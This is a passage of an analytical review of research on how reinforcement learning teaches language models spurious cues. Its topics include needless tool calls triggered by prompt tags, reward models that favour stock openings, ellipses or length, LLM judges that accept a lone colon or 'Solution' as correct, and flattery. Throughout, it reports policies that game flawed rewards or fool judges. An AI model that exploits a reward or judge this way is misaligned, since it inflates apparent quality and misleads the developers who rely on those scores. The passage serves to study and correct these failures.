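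The paper doesn't make clear what the search rates are percentages of. All the accuracies are multiples of 0.2, as they would be with 500 test questions, but many of the search rates, such as 2.7% and 0.9%, are not. The search rates may be shares of all tool calls, in which case +39.2 would not mean that the agent searched on an extra 39% of the problems.

Each row comes from a single training run of 30 steps. With 64 prompts per step, the agent saw each question about twice, and the learning rate warmed up over the first ten steps. The larger effects far exceed anything in the agents trained without cues, so they are unlikely to be due to chance, but the order of the three cues could easily change with another random seed. The researchers also switched off the KL penalty, which would have penalised the agent for searching more often on factual questions but, at p = 0, not on tagged maths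 problems.

The cues are artificial, but one like the answer-tag instruction could arise by accident. A developer who merges a search dataset with a maths dataset, each with its own prompt template, creates the same link between format and tool.

Yang and colleagues don't report how often the agent searched when a factual question lacked its usual tag (the t-only case). Skipping a search that the answer depends on would be a worse error than running a needless one. There is some precedent for this kind of failure. *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments* (2024) reports that agents trained by reinforcement learning on one wording of the prompt succeeded with that wording and failed with others.

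The code cues had almost no effect on Python calls. On factual questions, the notebook header lowered the rate of Python calls by 0.3 points, and "[CODE]" raised it by 0.7 to 3.8. The script line raised it by about 5 points, but the increase was similar in an agent that had never trained with that line (4.1 and 5.3 points on the two sets of questions), so training added little or nothing to the effect.

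### Competence with the tool

Yang and colleagues attribute the difference between search cues and code cues to what the agent had learned. During training, its accuracy on held-out factual questions rose from about 45% to about 75%, while its accuracy on DeepMath stayed between 45% and 50%. They suggest that a cue becomes linked to a tool only when the agent has learned to use that tool reliably for its intended task.

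"Competence" is a loose word for this, since the agent solved about 90% of the GSM8K problems before any training. The factual questions differed because the agent improved on them during training. In these runs, GRPO compared eight attempts at each question. If the attempts with a search are right more often, searching becomes more likely after prompts of that kind, which include the tag. Training doesn't push the agent towards Python if attempts with it do no better than attempts without it, so there is no growing tendency to use Python that could become linked to the cue. The accuracy curves fit this account, but they don't show how often the agent used Python on maths problems, so they can't distinguish an agent that uses Python badly from one that rarely needs it.

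Another experiment with GRPO seems at first to contradict the competence explanation. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned GSM8K into multiple-choice questions and always put the right answer at option A. On a test with shuffled options, Qwen2.5-1.5B then chose A about 99% of the time and got 26% right, compared with 67% after training on shuffled options. The larger Qwen2.5 models, which are better at maths, kept most of their accuracy. Size doesn't fully explain the difference, because Llama 3.1-8B fell from 82% to 31%.

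The two results are compatible because the cues work differently. Following "Choose A" replaces solving the problem, so it gains the most reward for a model that often gets the problem wrong. With the web-index tag, the agent still has to search and read the results, so it must have learned to search before the tag can trigger the habit. Yang and colleagues warn that agents may become more susceptible to such cues as they improve. At most, that applies to cues that trigger a skill, and the evidence for those only compares one tool that helped with one that didn't. Training on maths problems where Python clearly raises accuracy would test this directly.

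### Semantic fit between cue and tool

The code cues might also have failed because they suggest Python less strongly than the search cues suggest searching. To separate this from competence, the researchers swapped the cues, adding code cues to the factual questions and search cues to the maths problems. With the original runs, this makes four combinations:

| Questions that carried the cue | Behaviour measured | Search cue | Code cue |
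|---|---|---|---|
| factual (accuracy rose in training) | needless searches on maths problems | +7.7 to +39.2 | 0.0 to +3.5 |
| maths (accuracy stayed flat) | Python calls on factual questions | −1.2 to +2.2 | −0.3 to +5.2 |

The top row shows that competence with a tool isn't enough to form a habit of using it needlessly. The agent had learned to search in both cases, but a code cue on the factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points. The bottom row is weaker evidence about search cues on maths problems, because the agent hadn't improved with the tool, and the cue didn't match it. Either could explain why no habit formed.

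Even the top row compares a cue that suits the tool with one that suggests a different tool, and no run used a neutral cue, such as a nonsense word. A notebook header may steer the agent towards Python on a maths problem and so hide a learned link between the header and searching. The results for the agent trained without cues tentatively support this. Its search rate on DeepMath was 2.4% without the header and 0.2% with it. Relative to that drop of 2.2 points, the header's trained effect of +3.5 becomes 5.7, close to the 6.7 that the same calculation gives for the reference tag. On GSM8K, however, the gap remains large, at 0.6 for the header and 18.7 for the tag.

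Semantic fit also doesn't explain how the three search cues rank by effect. The answer-tag instruction had the largest effect on DeepMath, though it mentions neither sources nor the web. The researchers chose it because its format is common in systems that answer from retrieved documents, which is a reason to expect some fit with search, but not the closest fit of the three.

An experiment on rating image quality does include neutral cues. In *Of Chains and Gains*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model that reads images and text, rewarding it for matching people's ratings. They added a "high" or "low" version of a cue to each prompt. In one run per cue, the "high" version went with the better images about 90% of the time, and in a control run they shuffled the cues. The table shows how much the model's rating of the *same* image changes when the cue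 switches from "low" to "high".

| Cue | Before training | After training with the cue aligned | After training with the cue shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| the letter A or B | −0.01 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| a neutral sentence, eight times or once | −0.03 | 0.59 | −0.01 |
| a good-quality or bad-quality source | 0.24 | 1.36 | 0.01 |
| a preliminary rating of 4.50 or 1.50 | 0.82 | 1.37 | 0.01 |

The meaningful cues ended up with the most influence, as semantic fit predicts. But the preliminary rating already had much of its influence before training. Training added only 0.55 to it, compared with 0.62 for the repeated sentence, which has nothing to do with image quality. So fit partly reflects a tendency the model had before training, and a meaningless cue can gain as much influence from training if it is prominent enough. On maths problems, Yang and colleagues' search cues had little influence before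 training, changing the model's search rate by less than half a point.

In supervised fine-tuning, a model can learn to rely on a cue with no relevant meaning if the cue is reliable enough. Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, fine-tuned three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions in which the note "(Reward: 5)" always marked the right option. When they moved the note to a wrong option, the models chose that option at least 97% of the time. The rate was just as high when the training note used the made-up word "Florp". However, the note identifies the right answer during training, whereas the web-index tag only repeats what the agent could tell from the question's topic. Learning to use the note therefore helps a model much more, whatever word the note contains.

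### How reliable the cue has to be

Yang and colleagues also varied the correlation between the answer-tag instruction and the factual questions. They define this correlation as the share of training prompts with the cue that go with the search tool. They don't say how many prompts had the cue, so converting their correlation levels into p requires an assumption. The last two columns are calculated under different assumptions and are not figures from the paper. For the first column, the assumption is that 500 of the 1,000 prompts had the cue at every level. For the second, it is that all 500 factual questions kept the cue and the researchers added it to as many maths problems as each level required.

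| Correlation | Search effect, DeepMath | Search effect, GSM8K | p, if 500 prompts carry the cue | p, if all factual questions carry it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | +21.7 | +9.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | +12.1 | +9.0 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 80% | +11.7 | +8.4 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| 60% | +1.4 | 0.0 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 50% | +2.1 | +0.7 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Under either assumption, the habit disappeared somewhere between p = 0.10 and p = 0.21, well inside the range of 0.01 to 0.5 that the GPT-2 tasks covered. The first assumption also implies that some factual questions lost their cue, so training would have included t-only prompts, which were absent from the GPT-2 experiments.

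The researchers describe the drop between 80% and 70% as a threshold effect and leave open whether it holds for other cues and longer training. With only one run per level, even the drop is uncertain. At 50%, the cue carries no information about the type of question, yet the effect on DeepMath was +2.1, so differences of a couple of points are probably noise. A fall from 11.7 to 0.0 is harder to attribute to noise, but a few more runs at 70% and 80% could show a gradual decline instead. Jia and Wu also found that reliance rose sharply with the cue's reliability, and where the rise began depended on the model. When the note marked the right option 95% of the time, Gemma followed it less often than Qwen3 and Llama did. These results therefore don't establish 80% as a safe limit for other models or cues.

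### Why the final-answer reward leaves the habit in place

At 100% correlation, training contains no tagged maths problems, so the agent is never rewarded on one. At 80%, it contains at least 100, but the agent still searched because the reward is 1 for a right answer with or without a search. If all eight attempts at a problem are right, they get the same score, so GRPO doesn't favour those without a search.

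The reward can discourage needless searches only if they lead to wrong answers. The web-index agent's accuracy on GSM8K was 83.0% with the prefix and 84.4% without it, so any such pressure would be weak. Training on a tagged maths problem therefore discourages reliance on the cue less than training on an s-only prompt in the GPT-2 tasks, where text with the wrong sentiment always lost reward. Accuracy fell further with the answer-tag instruction, from 93.4% to 81.6%. If searching caused part of that drop, the reward discouraged needless searches more in the correlation runs than it would have with the web-index prefix, and the web-index habit might survive at lower correlations.

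Rewarding an agent for its final answer can encourage needless searching even without a cue. In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a search agent on such a reward. By step 50, almost every response included a search. Later in training, about half of all searches came after the agent had already found enough evidence.

### The penalty for unnecessary calls

To supervise the choice of tool directly, Yang and colleagues subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each tool call that GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, judged unnecessary. They gave the judge the question, the tool and the agent's input to the tool. They told it to count a tool as necessary only if a competent model could not answer correctly without it, and not to count uses for convenience, such as simple arithmetic or double-checking.

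A right answer with one needless search now earns 0.5 instead of 1, and with two it earns 0, the same as a wrong answer without a search. All three search-cue agents trained this way had search rates of 0.3% or less on maths problems, with or without the cue. They were about as accurate on these problems as the agents trained without cues, or more accurate.

The penalty seems to have applied from the start of training, so the agents may never have learned the cue, and the result doesn't show that they unlearned it. It is also unclear how the penalty could have taught them to ignore the tag on maths problems. If these runs used the same fully correlated training set, no maths problem in it had a tag. The penalty could then apply only to untagged maths problems, where the agent rarely searched anyway, and to tagged factual questions that the judge thought a competent model could answer from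 memory.

The agents may have learned to search only when a question needs it, or they may have searched less on everything, including factual questions. Search rates near zero on maths problems fit both possibilities, and the researchers report neither search rates nor accuracy on factual questions for these runs. If the agents did search less on everything, the competence explanation would predict the result without any change in how they treat cues, because an agent that never learns to search has no search habit for a tag to trigger.

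When Tang and colleagues penalized each search call by a fixed amount, the agent searched much less, its accuracy fell below that of the agent with no penalty, and training collapsed around step 250. Yang and colleagues' penalty is more selective, but it depends on how well its judge identifies needless searches. Whether a question needs a search also changes during training. In Tang and colleagues' runs, the share of questions the agent could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300.

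However, training can cut needless calls without losing accuracy. Tang and colleagues compared attempts with the search engine switched off and on, and penalised searches on questions the agent could answer without it. On other questions, they penalised only searches beyond the fewest that any successful attempt used. Their 7-billion-parameter agent averaged 48.7% on seven sets of factual questions with about one search per question, while the most accurate rival averaged 49.8% with more than two. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that a more balanced reward cut unnecessary calls by 66.7% in a 7-billion-parameter model and 60.7% in a 32-billion-parameter one, with no loss of accuracy. Neither paper tested whether a tag could bring the needless calls back.

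A link between tag and search could survive in the penalised agents without showing in their behaviour, even if they still search when they should. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, found something like this with hints such as "I believe the answer is B". They trained two models with four methods, one of which uses reinforcement learning, to answer as if the hint were absent. All four methods weakened the hint's effect, but mostly when the hint came before the answer options, as it had in training. In one of the two models, the reinforcement learning method's effect depended least on the hint's position. For the errors that remained, the researchers reset a few attention heads (parts of the network that carry information from one word to another) to the values they take without the hint. This corrected 60% to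 91% of those errors, much as it had before training, so the pathway that carried the hint was still in use.

Training a model further is another way to look for a hidden habit. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained two models to follow hints towards wrong answers, then tried to suppress the habit and checked whether it returned. In GPT-OSS-20B, supervised fine-tuning on correct reasoning cut the share of right answers that a hint could overturn from 70.3% to 5.9%, but they found that this kind of suppression was often shallow and easy to reverse. GRPO did about as well in that model but failed in the smaller Qwen3-4B, where the share rose from 71.9% to 74.8%. Qwen3-4B had rarely resisted hints before GRPO, which therefore probably had too few good responses to reinforce.

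Mishra and colleagues trained their always-A models for 200 more steps of GRPO with the options shuffled. Some recovered on the maths questions, but two of the three runs of Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose A about 84% of the time on a small set of questions from other subjects. A similar test could be run on the agents trained with the penalty, by removing it, continuing to train on the final-answer reward, and checking whether the tag regains its effect faster than it gains one in a model that never had the habit.

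## Learned rewards that absorb a cue: openings, punctuation and length

The agents that searched needlessly gained no reward from it, because their reward depended only on the final answer. A reward model trained on human judgements, however, can reward a cue directly. If it gives a higher score to any answer that opens with "Sure, here is the response:", a policy can raise its reward by opening every answer this way, even if the people who compared the answers didn't care about the phrase. Adding prompts on which the cue is misleading helped in some of the GPT-2 experiments, but it would not help here, because the reward model would give the phrase a higher score on those prompts too.

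### How a comparison credits a cue

Most reward models learn from pairs of responses to the same prompt. In the standard form, which Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) set out in *RRM*, the model gives each response a score r, and the difference between two scores determines the probability that people prefer the first response:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and turns 0 into 0.5. Training minimises −log P for the choices people actually made. A simplified reward shows how a cue gets credit:

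1. Let the reward be r = w_q · quality + w_a · cue, where "cue" is 1 if the response contains the cue and 0 if it doesn't. Both weights start at zero.
2. Each comparison changes w_a in proportion to (1 − P) × (cue in the preferred response − cue in the rejected response), where P is the probability the model currently gives to the choice people made.
3. If both responses contain the cue, or neither does, w_a stays the same. It rises if only the preferred response contains the cue and falls if only the rejected one does.
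4. At the start, P is 0.5 for every pair. The weight therefore rises on average if the cue is more common among preferred responses than among rejected ones.

The calculation doesn't use people's reasons for choosing a response. However, the factor 1 − P limits how much weight the cue gains. Once the model can recognise quality, P is close to 1 for the pairs where quality explains the choice, so those pairs add little to the cue's weight. How much weight the cue keeps therefore depends on how well the model can judge quality. Extractability probably matters here as well, because a fixed opening is much easier to detect than a sound argument.

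If the model can't judge quality at all, the cue's weight settles at the logarithm of the ratio between the two kinds of pair. These are invented numbers for 1,000 comparisons:

| Cue | Pairs with the cue only in the preferred response | Pairs with the cue only in the rejected response | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| more than 300 words | 300 | 200 | 0.41 |
| the word "certainly" | 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
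| a stock opening | 100 | 0 | no limit |

A cue's final weight depends on how one-sided it is, not how common. A rare cue takes longer to learn because few pairs push its weight up, but it can end up with a larger weight than length does.

Reinforcement learning then magnifies even a small weight. The optimal policy under a KL penalty multiplies the odds of a response with the cue, relative to an equally good one without it, by exp(w_a/β). In the data, the longer response won 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5, and the reward model's weight for length reflects this accurately. With β = 0.1, that weight multiplies the odds of a long answer by 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, so a policy that started with long answers half the time would end up writing them 98% of the time.

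In the extreme case, the amount of the cue in a response rises in exact proportion to the response's quality. Liu and colleagues show that it is then impossible to tell from the comparisons whether the cue affects people's preferences, because a reward that uses quality alone and one that uses both fit the data equally well. This is the same tie as at p = 0 in the clinic example, but it arises one stage earlier, when the reward is learned.

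### Sudoku grids and ellipses

The clearest early experiments come from Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*. They turned Sudoku into a writing task. A small network reads the first 36 to 80 cells of a grid and writes the rest, and a second network, trained on grids labelled valid or invalid, supplies the reward. The rules of Sudoku provide the true reward, so anyone can check what the policy has learned. The researchers built three training sets for the reward model, each with a different flaw:

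| Flaw in the reward model's training set | Reward model's test accuracy | What the policy wrote |
|---|---|---|
| 500 of 1,000,000 grids are invalid but labelled valid, and these are the only grids that end in 7 | 99.3% | about 80% of grids ended in 7, and fewer than 15% were valid |
| in 99.9% of invalid grids, the last nine numbers contain a repeat | 99.9% | early in training, 92.8% of grids without such a repeat were invalid |
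| every grid ends in 1 | 96.5% | average reward rose above 0.8, but fewer than 10% of grids were valid |

In the first set, the pattern made up only 0.05% of the examples, yet the reward model accepted all 1,000 invalid full-length grids ending in 7 that the researchers tested. It had never seen a grid ending in 7 labelled "invalid", so the cue always appeared with the label "valid", like the stock opening in the table above. Its test accuracy was still high because the test grids came from the same set and had the same labelling error. A network trained to imitate the grids labelled valid, mistakes included, completed 74.7% of the puzzles correctly, so it was reinforcement learning that turned a rare labelling error into the policy's main behaviour.

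The second set contains no labelling errors, so it is closer to the case in which people judged correctly. The cue comes from the invalid examples, which the researchers sampled at random. Nine random digits are all different only about one time in a thousand, so a grid without a repeat was almost always labelled "valid", although having no repeat is only one of many conditions that a valid grid must meet. During the first 1,500 training steps, invalid grids without a repeat had an average reward of 0.983, almost as high as the 0.999 for valid ones. Grids with a repeat still averaged 0.670, so the reward model also made errors that this cue doesn't explain.

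In the third set, the reward model erred because it had no data on grids ending in 2 to 9, rather than because it had absorbed a cue. It wrongly accepted 659 of 1,000 invalid grids with those endings, compared with 1 of 1,000 invalid grids ending in 1. Something similar happened with real text when Pang and colleagues rewarded a summariser for being faithful to a set of articles. The shortest summary in the reward model's training data had 7 tokens, but after reinforcement learning, more than 90% of the policy's summaries had at most 2 tokens.

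The punctuation example comes from Chinese-to-English translation. Experts had marked up to five error spans in each translation, and a scorer learned to predict whether each token was free of errors. The policy's reward was the sum of these scores. The experts had left 98.3% of the ellipses ("...") unmarked, and the scorer gave an ellipsis nearly the maximum score throughout training. By the end, more than three quarters of the policy's translations contained one. In one version of the experiment, the policy's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, was 23.1 before reinforcement learning and never more than 21.0 afterwards.

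The 98.3% figure is hard to interpret without the same figure for all tokens, because each translation had at most five marked spans and most words were presumably free of errors too. Summing the reward over tokens may matter as much as the correlation. Each token adds its own score, so inserting an ellipsis adds almost a full point wherever it goes, and few other tokens can go almost anywhere without creating an obvious error. Averaging over tokens would remove most of this incentive, so rerunning the experiment with an average would show how much of the effect comes from the correlation.

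Pang and colleagues did not test forbidding the policy to write a favoured token. They suspect it would move on to other tokens, or to features that are harder to spot. Their other runs make this plausible. In one, the policy inserted the word "conduct", producing phrases like "able to conduct the evidence", and in another it overused "in accordance with". "Conduct" made up only 0.01% of the tokens in the reward model's data, but about 95% of its occurrences were unmarked. However, these runs used newly trained reward models, so they show that different reward models have different weaknesses, not that one policy switches from one weakness to another.

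These results are evidence that such failures can happen, but they provide little evidence of how often they do. The Sudoku policies had only 43,000 parameters, and the researchers chose the KL penalty that gave the highest reward from the flawed reward model. A stricter penalty would help in some cases, though in a German-to-English task the policy became repetitive even with a strict one. Pang and colleagues suggest studying how a spurious feature's minimum description length and share of the data affect how easily a policy exploits it. Cruz and colleagues later varied both quantities, but with a reward that did not depend on the spurious feature.

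### Judges that accept a colon as an answer

Developers increasingly use a general-purpose language model as the judge instead of training a reward model on comparisons. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a training run in which the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, received a question, a reference answer and the policy's response, and output yes or no to indicate whether the response matched the reference. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and consisted mostly of openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge marked as correct.

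Zhao and colleagues then gave a range of judges ten such empty responses, all of which should be rejected. The table shows each judge's acceptance rate for four of them on GSM8K, the school-level maths problems, and its average rate for all ten across five sets of questions.

| Judge | Blank space | Colon | "Thought process:" | "Solution" | Average, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 88.5% | 89.2% | 86.5% | 82.2% | 80.6% |
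| Qwen2.5-72B | 89.0% | 90.8% | 90.9% | 90.5% | 66.8% |
| GPT-4o | 35.9% | 24.4% | 21.1% | 40.1% | 14.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.4% | 23.1% | 14.7% | 25.4% | 12.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 14.8% | 15.0% | 2.6% | 5.9% | 12.4% |
| o1 | 17.2% | 16.9% | 34.0% | 29.3% | 6.0% |

These models are all more than a year old, and newer ones may do better. The results also differ from the Sudoku case because nobody has shown that the judges learned to reward colons from human preferences, and most of them were never trained as reward models. A blank space works about as well as "Solution" on several judges, so they may be mishandling a missing answer.

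Another test supports this. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the judge's input, leaving only the response and the reference answer, Qwen2.5-72B's average error rate on GSM8K fell from 87.6% to zero. Perhaps the judge had been checking whether the *reference* answered the question. On a set of open-ended questions, the error rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority vote did not reliably reduce errors, and it raised Qwen2.5-7B's error rate on GSM8K from 12.8% to 87.6%.

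A more lasting remedy was to train a judge on counterexamples. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these as wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary judgements. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained on this mixture accepted 0.1% of the empty responses on average and agreed with human judgements as well as GPT-4o did. Most of the drop in the average came from the ordinary judgements, which on their own reduced the same base model's rate from 12.6% to 1.1%. The added examples mainly helped in the worst cases, cutting the highest error rate on any test from 11.5% to 2.9%.

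### Phrases in front of a response

In reward models trained on comparisons, a phrase in front of a response can change the ranking. Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, trained reward models on Reddit comments, using upvotes as the preference, and then put short statements such as "I am a woman." in front of the comments. In one test, they compared a comment with itself, so that only the statement differed. In another, they put the statement in front of the comment with fewer upvotes and checked whether the model still ranked the pair correctly. These are the results for Llama 2 7B on legal advice, where its accuracy without any statement was 79%:

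| Statement | Wins against the same comment without it | Change in accuracy when it precedes the worse comment |
|---|---|---|
| "I am a woman." | 98.8% | −18.0 points |
| "I am a man." | 93.0% | −3.7 points |
| "I am black." | 99.4% | −15.2 points |
| "I am white." | 90.6% | −4.7 points |

The first column overstates the effect, because when two responses are identical apart from the statement, even a tiny difference in score decides every comparison. The second column better shows how much the statement matters relative to the content of a comment. By that measure, "I am a man." matters little even though it wins 93% of the time, whereas "I am a woman." can overturn many rankings.

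The bias seems to come from the comparison data, because the base models favoured different statements before training but similar ones afterwards. On Anthropic's comparison data, where the responses are machine-written, the reward models favoured responses without a statement. The Reddit models may therefore be responding partly to a first-person opening, which is more natural in a comment written by a person. A neutral statement such as "I am a reader." would help to separate this from a preference for one group over another, but Kumar and colleagues did not include one. They also tested only reward models, not policies trained on them.

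Liu and colleagues planted an opening in a reward model's training data, so they knew where the preference for it came from. They added "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the preferred responses and none of the rejected ones. To test the reward model, they sampled 8 or 64 answers to a prompt from Google's Gemma-2-9b, added the phrase to a random share of them, and used the reward model to choose the best. This procedure, best-of-N selection, shows which answers a reward model scores highly without any further training.

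If 5% of answers contain the phrase, a reward model whose scores don't depend on it will pick an answer with the phrase 5% of the time. A reward model that always scores such answers highest will pick one whenever the sample includes one, which happens 34% of the time with 8 answers and 96% with 64. Liu and colleagues report that the phrase influenced the ordinary reward model more than one trained with their remedy.

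### Off-topic answers as counterexamples

Liu and colleagues' remedy doesn't require anyone to identify the cue. They use responses written for other prompts to add two kinds of comparison to the training data. In one, a response to the prompt beats an off-topic response. In the other, two off-topic responses tie. Off-topic responses can also be long or contain stock phrases and bullet points, so in the added comparisons these features appear in losing responses or make no difference to the result. An off-topic answer that opens with "Sure, here is the response:" plays roughly the same role for the reward model as an s-only prompt did for the GPT-2 policies.

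They trained Gemma-2-9b as a reward model on 700,000 comparisons, and again on 2.4 million after adding the new ones. They then used each reward model to choose among sampled answers, and to label training pairs for a new policy trained with DPO. An automatic evaluator compared the results with GPT-4's answers:

| Policy | Reward model | Win rate against GPT-4 | Win rate adjusted for length | Average length, characters |
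|---|---|---|---|---|
| best of 64 answers | ordinary | 57.6% | 40.5% | 2,992 |
| best of 64 answers | with off-topic answers | 63.0% | 62.8% | 1,770 |
| trained with DPO | ordinary | 41.1% | 33.5% | 2,416 |
| trained with DPO | with off-topic answers | 43.3% | 52.5% | 1,723 |

The reward model improved from 80.6% to 84.2% on RewardBench, a collection of test comparisons, but its accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also found this kind of added data effective.

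Liu and colleagues overstate their result when they claim to prove that the added comparisons remove any causal influence of such features on the learned preference. The original comparisons are still in the training set, and in the planted-phrase experiment the phrase still appears only in preferred responses whenever both answers are on topic. A reward model could learn to check relevance first and then use the phrase to choose between two on-topic answers. The off-topic answers make the phrase a less reliable cue overall, but they provide no example in which a good answer without the phrase is preferred to a worse, on-topic answer with it.

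### When length is spurious

Length is the most familiar cue that learned rewards absorb. By 2024, Singhal and colleagues and Park and colleagues had documented rewards that correlate with length and policies that write too much, according to *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026). In the comparison data that Liu and colleagues used, the preferred response was the longer one in about 60% of pairs.

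That figure alone doesn't show a flaw, because people may rightly prefer a fuller answer. Suppose someone asks how to return a faulty kettle. One answer says that the shop must give a refund, and a longer one adds the deadline and the address. Raters who choose the longer answer want those details, which take extra words to include.

Lamparth and colleagues call a feature spurious if the true reward doesn't depend on it once the prompt and all the other measured features are fixed. Whether length is spurious therefore depends on which other features are measured. If one of them is "states the deadline", length adds no information about the true reward and is spurious. But if the only others are tone and politeness, length is the best available sign of a complete answer and counts as relevant, so a developer who removes its influence also removes some of the influence of completeness.

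The best-of-64 results above suggest that much of the length in that experiment was padding. The answers became 41% shorter, yet they won more often even without an adjustment for length. But the evaluator was automatic, and human readers might have wanted some of what the shorter answers left out. A more direct test would be to have raters compare an answer with a padded version that contains the same information.

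### Removing length from the reward

Several methods estimate how much of a reward comes from length and subtract that amount. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested one, a calibration method by Huang and colleagues, on five reward models. On AlpacaEval, the set of general instructions from the previous experiment, the method nearly eliminated the correlation between reward and length, reducing its average size from 0.316 to 0.037.

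That correlation pools responses to different prompts, while best-of-N selection compares only responses to the same prompt. An invented example shows how the two can differ:

| Prompt | Length of answer | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 words | 2 |
| A | 200 words | 0 |
| B | 300 words | 3 |
| B | 400 words | 1 |

Across all four answers, the correlation between length and reward is zero. But for each prompt, the shorter answer scores 2 points higher, so it is always selected.

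Lamparth and colleagues found this pattern in practice. Within prompts on AlpacaEval, all four of the stronger reward models ended with a negative correlation with length, and in three of them it was stronger than the original correlation. The correction had overshot, replacing a bias towards long answers with one towards short ones. On GSM8K, however, all five reward models favoured longer answers after the correction, and the four stronger ones did so more than before. The effect on quality was mixed. On AlpacaEval, the length-adjusted win rate fell below its original level for two reward models and rose for two others, and accuracy on GSM8K dropped by 3.6 points for one.

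They also ran reinforcement learning with an explicit charge for length. They trained Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens, with four runs at each setting. These are the averages at the two ends:

| Measure | No charge | 8 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| response length, tokens | 204 | 170 |
| accuracy on short factual questions (TriviaQA) | 0.56 | 0.41 |
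| average confidence the model states | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| how well stated confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Training without the length penalty also left accuracy and confidence unchanged, so the penalty caused the damage. Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as *reward bias substitution*, meaning that once length no longer raises the reward, the policy exploits a related feature, here confident wording. This explanation is reasonable, because reward models tend to score hedged answers lower and hedges add length. But stated confidence rose by only 0.04 while factual accuracy fell by 0.15, and a model penalized for length may just do worse on factual questions. The experiment is strong evidence that a length penalty can have harmful side effects and weaker evidence that a second bias replaced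 the first.

In GRPO runs by Lamparth and colleagues, a length penalty did not significantly change how often the model gave in to the user. The researchers also examined 14,375 model responses to Reddit posts whose writers other users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that took the writer's side were about 125 characters shorter, so a length penalty might encourage this kind of flattery. However, they found no reliable link with length when they asked the models for a simple verdict instead.

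*HARVE* (2026) removes several features at once. A reward model's last layer is a vector (a list of numbers), and the score measures how far the response's internal representation points along that vector. *HARVE* takes pairs of responses, one good and one that exploits the reward, and finds the directions in which their representations differ. It then subtracts the part of the vector that lies along those directions, which requires no retraining. On 1,203 pairs covering 13 ways of exploiting a reward, it made eight reward models more robust and did better than fine-tuning them.

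Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on fixed test data cannot always show whether correcting a reward model will improve the policy trained on it. In their example, the same reward model, correction and test data lead to four different outcomes, depending only on the policy that training starts from. The correction works cleanly in one outcome and makes the policy worse in another, but any score computed on the test data is the same in all four. They recommend running best-of-N selection or a short round of reinforcement learning from at least two starting policies, and measuring confidence and flattery as well as length. None of the 30 earlier papers they surveyed reports everything this would require.

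### Biases that travel with quality

The responses people compare often come from the policy that developers are about to train. If that policy's better responses happen to share a habit, people who choose the better response also choose the habit, even if they don't care about it. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) tests this with a version of Qwen2.5-7B whose biased responses also tend to be its better ones. Annotators showed no preference for the bias itself, but the bias appeared in 19.4% of the policy's responses at the start and in all of them after training with PPO or DPO.

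Best-of-N selection had a milder effect, raising the share of biased responses from 20% with a single sample to 60% with the best of 16. A reward that always favoured biased responses would have chosen one about 97% of the time, so this reward favoured them often but not always. That preference is enough for PPO to raise the share to 100%, as the arithmetic for long answers would suggest. DPO had the same result without a separate reward model, so the problem is in the comparisons.

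In these experiments, the win rate rose with the bias, and for DPO and best-of-N selection the two had a perfect rank correlation. A developer who watched only the win rate would have seen steady improvement. More careful annotators would not help, since each choice may already be correct. The comparisons would have to include good responses without the bias, but a policy that rarely writes such responses can't supply many.

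## Creature words in ChatGPT: a reward for one personality that affected the others

ChatGPT began mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in its metaphors. One of the examples from users in Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) is "Because ovens are filthy little goblins". One of OpenAI's rewards encouraged the habit. Unlike the reward models in the previous section, which favoured a phrase wherever it appeared, this reward applied only when the prompt told ChatGPT to adopt a "Nerdy" personality. The habit also grew more common without that prompt. Most of what is known about the cause comes from OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), published on 29 April.

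### From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for the check to include them. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find the increases especially alarming at the time.

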